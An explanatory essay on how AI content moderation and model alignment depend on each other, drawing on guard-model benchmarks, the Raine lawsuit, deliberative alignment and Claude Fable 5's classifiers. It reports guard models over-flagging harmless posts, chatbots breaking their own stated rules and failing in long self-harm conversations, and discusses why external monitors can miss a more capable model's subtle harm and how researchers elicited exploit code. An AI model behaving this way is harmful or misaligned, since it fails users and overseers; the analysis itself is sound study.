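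### OpenAI's all-or-nothing test

OpenAI tested its own models under harder conditions, giving each model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model labelled the content correctly under every policy. The October 2025 results appear below, with F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
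| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

A model that scores 46.3% may still get most of its individual decisions right. Suppose there are ten policies and a model is right about each of them 93% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 48% of the time (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot convert its figures into an error rate per policy.

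gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is gpt-oss-120b with extra training in applying policies, and that training raised its score on the all-or-nothing test by almost 14 percentage points. It also put the model slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. On the public datasets, where each model had a single set of rules to apply, the gaps were only two or three points. The extra training seems to help most when a model has to keep several sets of rules separate. The all-or-nothing test used OpenAI's own reference labels, so a company that defines harassment differently might get a different ranking.

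OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it when it works from the policy alone, so training one may be worth the effort for complex risks. gpt-oss-safeguard can also take so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content.

### Thresholds and rare violations

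Many classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless messages. Fatehkia and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys their filter, since a public chatbot may need a stricter setting than an internal office tool. Lu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each precedent. A precedent that only hints at hostility gets a high threshold, so it counts against a new post only if the two are very similar.

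Thresholds are hard to set because precision falls when violations are rare, as in the earlier example with 10,000 messages. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,000 violate the policy, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 950 of the violating chats but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 9%, so if the service blocked every flagged chat, about ten out of eleven blocks would be mistakes.

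Now add a second check that examines only the flagged chats, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Violating chats | Harmless chats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 855 | about 500 | about 63% |

Precision rises from 9% to 63%, but the share of violations caught falls from 95% to 85.5%, because the second check wrongly clears 95 of the violations that the first one caught. This kind of second check can only remove flags, so it can't recover the 50 violations that the first check missed. The first check therefore needs high recall, even if that means many false alarms.

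The second check covers only 10,940 chats, about 1% of the traffic, so it can be slow. OpenAI applies this reasoning in its two-stage system for biology and self-harm, where Safety Reasoner does the second check.

The arithmetic holds only if the second check is as accurate on flagged chats as on others. It may be less accurate, because harmless chats that one classifier wrongly flags, such as a thriller writer's questions about explosives, are likely to be misclassified by another. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of these harmless chats instead of 5%, precision would be 30%. A company therefore has to measure the second check on the chats the first one flags, not on a random sample.

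Majumdar and colleagues measured how much the rarity of violations affects moderation. Google's Gemini 3.5, given Bluesky's full policy, had a precision of 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. On random posts, only 2.7% of which broke the rules, its precision was 0.55 and its recall was 0.67. Everything that Bluesky's own system flagged in the random posts was a real violation, but it caught only 12% of the violations. The figures for random posts are rough because the sample of 1,000 contained so few violations.

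A better classifier can improve precision without lowering recall. In November 2026 OpenAI released one that detects child sexual abuse material in images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Human reviewers would then have about half as many images to look at, and each would be about twice as likely to be abusive.

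### From a flag to an action

The policy also has to say what happens after a flag. The main options are to allow the content, warn the user, block the message, pass the case to a person, or send the request to a different model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Which option is reasonable depends on the precision of the flags. If one flag in three is wrong, mistaken warnings are a nuisance, but a mistaken police report could ruin someone's life.

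Companies often order their actions by severity. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier and measures to interrupt people who use ChatGPT to look for such material. According to Newsroom America, the user sees a warning that explains the consequences and where to find help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

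Moderation systems usually send a case to a human reviewer when a mistake would be serious or the software has no basis for a decision. Other organisations can use OpenAI's image classifier free of charge, but only if they can review flagged content and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). In Lu and colleagues' system, a person reviews a post when no precedent is similar enough to be counted in the vote. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, because a post unlike anything in the library is a case that the policy's writers may not have considered.

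### Who writes the rules when the policy is a prompt?

With older classifiers, policy specialists wrote the rules, annotators interpreted them, and engineers trained a model on the annotators' labels. When the policy is a prompt, anyone who can edit the prompt can change the rules in an afternoon. This lets small organisations set their own rules, which only large platforms could do before, though they may lack the skill to do it well.

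OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly broad filtering. It introduces a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar models, covering six subjects, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals, and romantic or violent role-play. Outside groups, including the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, helped decide what the policies should cover. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. Many developers will probably use them unchanged because writing precise rules is difficult, and OpenAI's view of what suits teenagers will then spread to other companies' products.

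Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, are more worried about online communities that govern themselves. In a volunteer-run forum, moderators write the rules, argue over difficult cases and revise the rules as the community changes. They learn whether a rule works by applying it. Neumann and colleagues argue that if a model applies the rules instead, the volunteers lose that expertise and the community loses part of its process for correcting itself. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that people can't get around it. Over time they may reword their rules to suit the model, which would limit the guidelines to what the software can apply.

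They also object on technical grounds that a community's prompt is usually not the only one. Models give priority to instructions from the company that built them, then to those of the business that runs the service, so a forum's rules may rank lowest, below instructions that its members can't see. This objection is strongest for a hosted service such as ChatGPT. A community that runs its own copy of an open model controls all the prompts, though not the training.

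The paper argues its case without an experiment, and some of the losses it describes also occur without prompts. For example, Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use those of the company that supplies its automated labelling. A prompt could be more transparent than Bluesky's unpublished rules if the community publishes it. Volunteer moderators are also often overworked and may be glad to hand over spam and obvious abuse to a model.

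But the results of Majumdar and colleagues support the central claim that a written policy does not settle the difficult cases. They gave two models the same 177 rules and asked them to cite the ones behind their decisions. About 40% of the rules were never cited by either model. Where the models disagreed, they tended to rely on different parts of the policy. For example, one would cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers also often disagreed about which model had decided better. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing a model therefore also means choosing a reading of the rules, and a forum's members might well want a say in that choice.

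Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how changes to a prompt alter a model's decisions, telling communities what the instructions are, and letting people contest the outcome. They also want language models only to assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because a model can't take responsibility for what it decides. A forum with a few hundred posts a day could have people make every decision, but a large chatbot service could do so only for the most serious actions, such as closing an account. Its users would have to rely on published rules and a working appeal for all other decisions.

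## Why does moderation depend on alignment?

On the simplest view of moderation, a filter needs no values of its own. People write the rules, software applies them, and a strict enough filter makes up for a poorly aligned model. The argument against this view has four premises:

1. A guard model is itself a trained language model, so it has to apply the policy it is given and not the habits of its own safety training.
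2. Rules and labels carry value judgements, so deciding what to block raises the same question as deciding what a model should value.
3. A filter outside the model may be unable to recognise everything that a more capable model can understand.
4. A flag protects nobody unless something responds to it.

If all four premises are true, a company can't replace alignment with moderation, because moderation will need a well-aligned guard model and often a well-aligned chatbot. The first premise has the most evidence, most of it from 2026.

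### Do guard models follow the policy they are given?

A guard model learns a general standard of what is unsafe during training. This standard helps when it is close to the policy the model has to enforce, but it interferes when a medical site wants to allow nudity, or when a bank wants to block investment advice, which ordinary safety training doesn't treat as dangerous.

*LPG* tests which of the two a model is relying on. It takes messages that broke a rule in a written policy and deletes only that rule, which changes the right verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". It applies this test to Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without written reasoning, and to DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to accept any policy. A separate test changes the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict.

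| Model | Accuracy, rules in original order | Accuracy, rules reordered | Consistency of verdicts across orders | Verdict changed to "safe" once the broken rule was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% | 82% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% | – |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 36% |

DynaGuard had the best accuracy with the rules in their original order, but it did by far the worst when a rule was removed. It still flagged about two-thirds of the messages that the missing rule had prohibited. A company choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model whose verdicts depended least on the rule in question.

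The researchers conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about a policy. That may be right, but DynaGuard is also twice the size of the Qwen model, so training is not the only difference between them. Some of the flags counted as wrong may be defensible too, because rules overlap. A message about stolen credit cards could still break a rule on fraud after someone deletes the rule on theft.

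The policy does affect what the models flag. When the researchers removed every rule, the three models called nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 0.06. A likely explanation for both results is that a list of prohibitions, whatever it contains, prompts the models to flag things that look bad in general.

Models show the same weakness with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 265 images and 28 policies. The policies cover seven kinds of risk, such as nudity and violence, in settings that include mainstream social media, journalism and medical education. Each image is paired with seven or eight policies on average, and all but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A model can't pass just by recognising that an image is risky, because the correct answer for the same image changes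 with the policy. The policy shift score gives credit only when a model handles such a change correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12b | 51.4% | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3b (general-purpose) | 50.9% | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3b | 52.2% | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general-purpose) | 57.3% | 0.40 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 67.8% | 0.58 | 45.5 |
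| Gemini 3 Flash (general-purpose) | 74.2% | 0.71 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7b | 78.1% | 0.77 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 0.90 | – |

Song and colleagues point out that many models have a respectable F1 score but a very low policy shift score. The F1 scores also overstate how well some of these models perform. About half the test cases are violations, so a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67. The small Qwen model, with an F1 of 0.61 and accuracy close to chance, is probably not far from that.

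Larger models handle policy shifts better. The 72-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model scored 27.4, compared with 2.4 for the smallest version, and the best closed models scored above 45. Some of the problem may therefore shrink as guard models become more capable. But Song and colleagues got the highest score from a fairly small model by training it on pairs of examples that share an image but have different policies, one of which permits what the other blocks. On policies unlike those in its training, the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 70%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78%.

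Both of these tests use policies that researchers wrote or adapted for the purpose. Majumdar and colleagues instead used Bluesky's policy, and gave it in full to both Llama Guard 4 and the general-purpose model it was made from, Llama 4. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, Llama 4 caught 96% of the violations and Llama Guard caught 61%. Llama Guard often missed targeted insults and profanity that the policy defines as "rude", and it missed some nudity because it classified the images as non-explicit. It may have missed these violations because it was trained to detect dangerous content, and neither kind is especially dangerous.

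The written policy did reduce wrongful flags. With its own built-in categories, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities. With Bluesky's policy it flagged 4.5%, while Llama 4 flagged 2%. Llama Guard is also a much smaller model than Llama 4, so its higher rate can't be attributed to its safety training alone.

Another guard model, Shieldstral, had the opposite problem. Its developers trained it to accept different policies, and it missed very little but flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts. The general-purpose Mistral model it came from flagged about 10%, and the human annotators flagged fewer than 3%.

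Majumdar and colleagues also faced a more basic obstacle, which was that Google's own filter kept some posts from reaching Gemini. When they gave the model examples of past moderation decisions to learn from, the filter blocked 11.4% of the requests about posts that Bluesky had labelled. A moderator has to look at forbidden material, but a service built to keep such material away from a chatbot may not allow it.

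The best evidence that moderation models don't have to rely on habits learned in training comes from Capital One's AdaGuard, which did well on policies kept out of its training. Kazemi Rad and colleagues set aside 20 categories of input before writing any training policies. They wrote several descriptions of each remaining category, sometimes deliberately varying the scope, so that the model couldn't rely on the usual meaning of a term like "harassment".

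DynaGuard kept flagging messages after the rule against them was removed, yet it still had an F1 score of 0.80 on the same unseen policies, compared with AdaGuard's 0.88. A model can score well on new policies without depending much on their wording, because most safety policies forbid roughly the same things. The removal test is harder to pass by luck, and a company choosing a guard model could run it on its own rules in an afternoon.

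Moderation still depends on alignment, because the successful guard models improved through training that made them follow the rules they were given, which is alignment in the ordinary sense. But a guard model needs a different kind of alignment from a chatbot. A chatbot should refuse to help with a poisoning whatever a user's instructions say, whereas a guard model should usually judge an insult or a nude photograph by the customer's standards rather than its own defaults. There are exceptions, because few developers would want a guard model to stop detecting child abuse material if one line of the policy were deleted.

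### Do rules and labels carry values?

Even a guard model that followed its rules perfectly would need good rules. Some moderation questions are nearly factual, such as whether a picture shows a real weapon, but others require deciding which considerations matter more.

One Bluesky post in Majumdar and colleagues' collection reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, citing the rule that protects provocative political opinion. Both rules are in Bluesky's policy and are relevant to the post. More context might help a little, but someone still has to decide how much rough political talk to tolerate in order to discourage violence.

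In other disagreements, one model seems to have been mostly right. When Gemma called a post "sexual" and Qwen called it "porn", the two researchers who reviewed the cases preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. But when Gemma called a post "rude" and Qwen called it safe, the reviewers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. The annotators in *AEGIS*, who agreed about 74% of the time, probably had both kinds of disagreement.

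Neumann and colleagues add that the same words can mean different things in different communities, so no central authority can settle their meaning for everyone. On this view, a label records someone's decision, and a model trained on the labels learns the decision but not the reasons for it.

Developers face much the same choices when they train a chatbot as when they moderate content. If a user might ask for a joke about punching a politician, the people writing the training examples have to decide whether the chatbot should write it. This is why companies often use one safety policy for both training and moderation. But moderation only sets limits, and developers aligning a model also have to decide how honest, deferential and cautious it should be in conversations that no content rule covers.

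The premise also doesn't show that moderation depends on alignment, because two activities can face the same question without either depending on the other. Newspapers, for example, moderated readers' letters for centuries before language models existed. The premise does imply that a company will still have to make the choice even with better software, and that a company that chooses badly will probably do so in both its filter and its model.

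### Can a filter recognise what a more capable model understands?

Filters run on every message, so companies want them to be cheap to run, and a cheap filter is usually a less capable model than the chatbot it guards. If the chatbot can process Welsh and the filter can't, the filter can't moderate a conversation in Welsh. Training the filter on Welsh fixes that case, but the chatbot can still process other inputs that the filter can't.

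Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under common cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient external filter can reliably stop harmful exchanges while letting harmless ones through.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million by using a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which people had regarded as a theoretical oddity. The example is fair, though plenty of theoretical oddities have stayed theoretical. The result rules out a general guarantee but gives no estimate of how much a filter will miss in practice. A filter that stops 95%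 of dangerous requests is worth having even without a guarantee.

The result also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, not checks that read its internal activity, such as the activation classifiers that OpenAI added for GPT-5.6. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals.

They worry partly that output filters will miss harm that is hard to see. They imagine a model writing a complex cost-cutting business plan that subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. Each page might look like ordinary advice. Recognising the harm would require understanding the plan, the business and the people it excludes, which is about as hard as writing the plan.

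Ball and colleagues raise two difficulties with using a guard as capable as the chatbot. Someone would have to align the guard, and if a trustworthy model of equal ability exists, it is unclear why anyone would run the untrusted one. They direct the second point at Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the plans of systems that act.

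The second difficulty is weaker because judging work and doing it are different jobs. A model that only assesses plans may be safe partly because it can't carry them out, and a customer who wants software still needs something that writes it. The first difficulty is much harder to resolve, because a weak guard leaves part of the protection to the chatbot's own alignment, and a strong guard needs to be well aligned itself.

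### Does a flag protect anyone?

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine centres on what happens after a filter recognises danger. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company already blocked some requests for copyrighted text and for pictures of public figures. Fortune (2025) reported the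 same total of 377, but its article covered the lawsuit and doesn't independently confirm the figure. No court has yet ruled on whether the figures are right or what they prove.

If the numbers are accurate, there was more than one kind of failure. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 had a score of 50% or less, and one such flag would justify very little intervention. The rise over four months would be much stronger evidence of a crisis, but a person or program would have to count the flags to notice it. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and that this "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that nobody did. It also alleges that an image he sent on the last day received a self-harm score of 0%. If so, detection failed at the most important moment, and a better response to flags would not have been enough.

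OpenAI disputes the account. In its formal answer in November 2025, it called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context". The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

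The case is now one of many. Tech Justice Law, which represents other plaintiffs, reports in *Case Update* that California's courts have brought together the lawsuits over GPT-4o, the model he used, for joint handling in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more families and individuals sued in October, and their lawyers expected to join the proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits the same week, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety.

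OpenAI itself says the help he received came from the chatbot's replies. Whether those replies were good enough is a question about alignment, and much of the complaint concerns the written rules for the model's behaviour. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

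The lawyers present these changes as a way to keep people using the product. The changes also have a respectable reason, since someone who confides in a chatbot and gets a stock refusal may conclude that asking for help is pointless. But a company that keeps the conversation open relies on the model to behave well throughout. The complaint cites OpenAI's own later tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which the model had a perfect score on single questions but scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

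Moderation does depend on alignment, but some flagged requests can be handled without it. The system can refuse to answer a request for a nerve gas recipe whatever the chatbot's character, and a human reviewer can close an account or call the police. Alignment becomes essential when silence would be a bad response, as with a person in distress. It also matters whenever the moderation system hands the request back to a model. Anthropic adds cautionary instructions to suspicious conversations, which works only if Claude follows them. Similarly, passing a blocked request from Fable 5 to another Claude model works only if that model handles it sensibly.

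### Does a small classifier need alignment?

Most of the argument so far concerns guard models and chatbots, and a sceptic could take it as a reason to use neither for moderation. A small classifier trained on labelled examples isn't given a written policy or instructions, so it can't misinterpret or disobey them. It also has no tendency to refuse requests or to please the user. People don't worry that a spam filter has hidden goals, and calling its training "alignment" would extend the term to nearly all machine learning.

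Some forms of moderation don't depend on alignment. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples makes ordinary errors, which a company can measure with recall and false positive rates and fix with better examples. OpenAI concedes that, with enough good labels, such a classifier can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

A moderation classifier gets its values from its training labels. People decided which examples were violations and chose the threshold for flagging content. The classifier reproduces their labeling decisions, including any that the company has since reversed, and its mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. The people who build the classifier therefore need good values, even though the classifier itself doesn't.

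A more promising design separates the facts from the rules. Song and colleagues used it to produce the correct answers for their image test. Three AI models answered factual questions about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. All three agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 answers. Ordinary computer code then applied each policy to the agreed facts. The code has no learned idea of safety to apply in place of the policy, and when the policy changes, an engineer can edit the code instead of retraining a model.

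This approach works less well for text, where whether something is an insult is hardly a plain question of fact. Even with images, someone had to choose which facts to record, and a policy can't make an exception for something nobody recorded. Someone also had to decide how the rules combine. In Song and colleagues' test, an image is unsafe if any one of the seven rules in force blocks it, even if the other six clearly allow it. That is sensible for a children's app, but a news archive might want a photograph's public importance to outweigh the blood in it. The code would apply either choice equally well.

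## Why does alignment depend on moderation?

Alignment depends on moderation both during training and after deployment. To teach a model what to refuse, developers need rules and labelled examples, which moderation work produces. After deployment, moderation has to deal with the problems that training did not solve. There is much more evidence for the second dependence than for the first.

### Moderation rules as training material

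OpenAI published the clearest example of rules as training material, a method called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Until then, developers had mostly used a safety policy to label good and bad answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy, in roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training.
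2. It collects prompts sorted by category, such as self-harm or erotic content. It adds the relevant part of the safety policy to each prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the rules, because they are no longer in front of it.
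5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grader with the policy scores new answers. The grader doesn't see the reasoning, so the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good.

OpenAI reported that o1, a model it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) better than the older GPT-4o and over-refused less. OpenAI's later reasoning models still learn the safety policies directly. The main drawback is that changing the policy requires more training, because the rules are stored in the model's parameters. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal moderation tool, avoids this retraining by reading the policy each time it runs.

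Much of the method comes from moderation. The categories in step 2 are a risk taxonomy, and the graders in steps 3 and 5 do much the same job as a guard model. Any gap in the policy carries over to the chatbot.

Developers can also use moderation labels in alignment training. Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts for their *AEGIS* dataset from Anthropic's public alignment data, which records human preferences about harmlessness, and had annotators label the resulting conversations for moderation. To try the labelled data in alignment training, they trained one copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three public collections of instructions and dialogues, and a second copy on the same collections plus the labelled data. They then tested both copies on MT-Bench, which scores answers in two-turn conversations out of 10.

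| MT-Bench score | Without moderation data | With moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.73 | 6.83 |
| First turn | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| Second turn | 6.18 | 6.39 |
| Science and technology questions | 8.20 | 8.93 |
| Extracting information | 6.60 | 6.45 |

The overall gain is too small to mean much, and more than half of the net gain came from science and technology questions, one of the eight kinds of task. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. Their experiment supports only the claim about usefulness, because MT-Bench doesn't test safety and they report no safety score for either copy.

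Moderation labels also provide only part of what a chatbot needs to learn. A label such as "criminal planning" identifies a conversation that went wrong, but someone still has to write or choose a good reply for the chatbot to learn from.

Alignment training depends on moderation, but fairly loosely. A company needs a safety policy to align a model, and the people who maintain that policy are often the ones who use it to moderate content. But a company with no filter could write the same policy purely for training.

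### Accidental and intentional harm

The case for moderation after training starts with the weaknesses of training. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made an early version of this case in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. They use "model alignment" to mean changes to the model itself, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

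They argue that alignment training largely solved the problem of offensive and biased output, and so made it possible to sell chatbots to the public. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could produce offensive stereotypes from an opening as innocent as "Two Muslims walked into a". Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Users can still trick a chatbot into insulting people, but this rarely happens by accident.

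They are much more pessimistic about deliberate misuse, because alignment can't stop a government that trains its own model or a scammer who pays someone a small amount to fine-tune the refusals out of a freely downloadable one. They therefore want society to protect the likely targets, such as social media and software, from people with unaligned models.

Between these extremes are ordinary users who occasionally do harmful things, such as a teenager who generates dozens of bullying messages. They use finished products and won't install and modify a model themselves, so the company that runs the product can search its logs for abuse and block offenders. Narayanan and colleagues treat alignment as one of several defences against this kind of misuse. They leave separate input and output filters out of their analysis, but searching logs and blocking offenders is also moderation.

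The argument about accidents still holds up well for insults and stereotypes, but less well for long conversations with vulnerable people, the subject of the Raine lawsuit, where harm can occur without anyone attacking the system. Narayanan and colleagues did acknowledge that some aligned chatbots had still been harmful.

The argument about determined attackers depends on the assumption that most of them don't need the best model. That is still true for the argument's original examples, scams and disinformation. It is less clearly true for hacking and biology, where Anthropic thinks its most capable models could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. If Anthropic is right, keeping attackers away from one company's model does deny them that help, at least until another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker protection.

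An incident from June 2026 supports the older view, though. Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Blocking the request on Fable 5 would therefore have protected almost nobody, since an attacker could have used another model.

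Narayanan and colleagues likened chatbot failures to social media moderation failures, which are usually minor individually, rather than to software security breaches, where one failure can be a disaster. They warned that the comparison might become less apt as AI systems grew more autonomous. It is already a poor fit for biological weapons, because a single answer to the wrong person could contribute to serious harm. Moderation of such requests has to meet a standard closer to that of software security.

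### Do models follow the rules they state?

Even when nobody is attacking a model, its developer may not know what it will refuse. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their rules on 45 subjects, then checked whether the models followed them.

Each model answered five questions about each subject, including when it would refuse, when it would help, and whether a request's framing mattered. Another model sorted the answers into types of rule. Under an "absolute" rule the model always refuses, a "conditional" rule has stated exceptions, and an "adaptive" rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. Mittal then started fresh conversations and gave the models harmful prompts, along with reworded versions that included misspellings, dialect and translations. The consistency score is the average share of test prompts on which a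 model did what its own rule predicted.

| Model | Subjects with an absolute rule (of 45) | Consistency score | Harmful prompts refused | Reworded prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The two models whose stated rule was most often to refuse everything followed their stated rules least often. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most consistent, but it gave no usable rule for 13 of the subjects. On hate speech, for example, it replied only that it couldn't share that. All four models had the same type of rule on only five subjects.

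Some of the mismatches are harmless. DeepSeek stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it broke this rule on all ten prompts about the subject, including one where it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The rule was unreasonable, and few people would want a filter to enforce it. The questionnaire may also have pushed the models towards stricter rules than they would otherwise have claimed, as Mittal acknowledges.

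A bigger problem with o4-mini's lead is that Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and counted a request as refused if Azure's own filter blocked it. That filter stopped the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before o4-mini received it. Some of what looks like consistent alignment may therefore be moderation, and the score doesn't separate the two. Mittal also describes DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorted the rules, as external to the audited models, although it is one of the four. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

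These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The refusal rates are probably the most useful figures, because they don't depend on the models' self-reports. GPT-4.1 refused two-thirds of the harmful prompts but fewer than a quarter of the reworded ones. A separate check gives the company a second chance to catch the rest, and it can apply a written rule that people can inspect. It may still misapply the rule, as many of the guard models in the removal and policy-shift tests did.

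### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same trained model, so comparing them comes close to isolating what moderation adds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. Fable 5 needed stronger moderation than Opus 4.8 because it was more capable and the same rate of mistakes could do more damage, not because it was less well aligned.

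It is also hard to train a model to tell customers apart, because a bank's security team and a thief may use the same words to ask how to exploit the same software flaw. Anthropic can check who an organisation is and then switch off some of the classifiers for it, which is much easier than training a separate model for each kind of customer. The first Mythos 5 users were the people who defend likely targets, which is close to what Narayanan and colleagues recommended.

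Fable 5's classifiers cover three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor. In cybersecurity, they cover both the writing of exploits and the other stages of an attack. When testers did not try to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at Fable 5's launch it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. One reason was a test in which its models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

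Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal, and for most people it probably is. Business customers also had to accept a new data retention rule, partly so that Anthropic could look for attacks spread over many requests.

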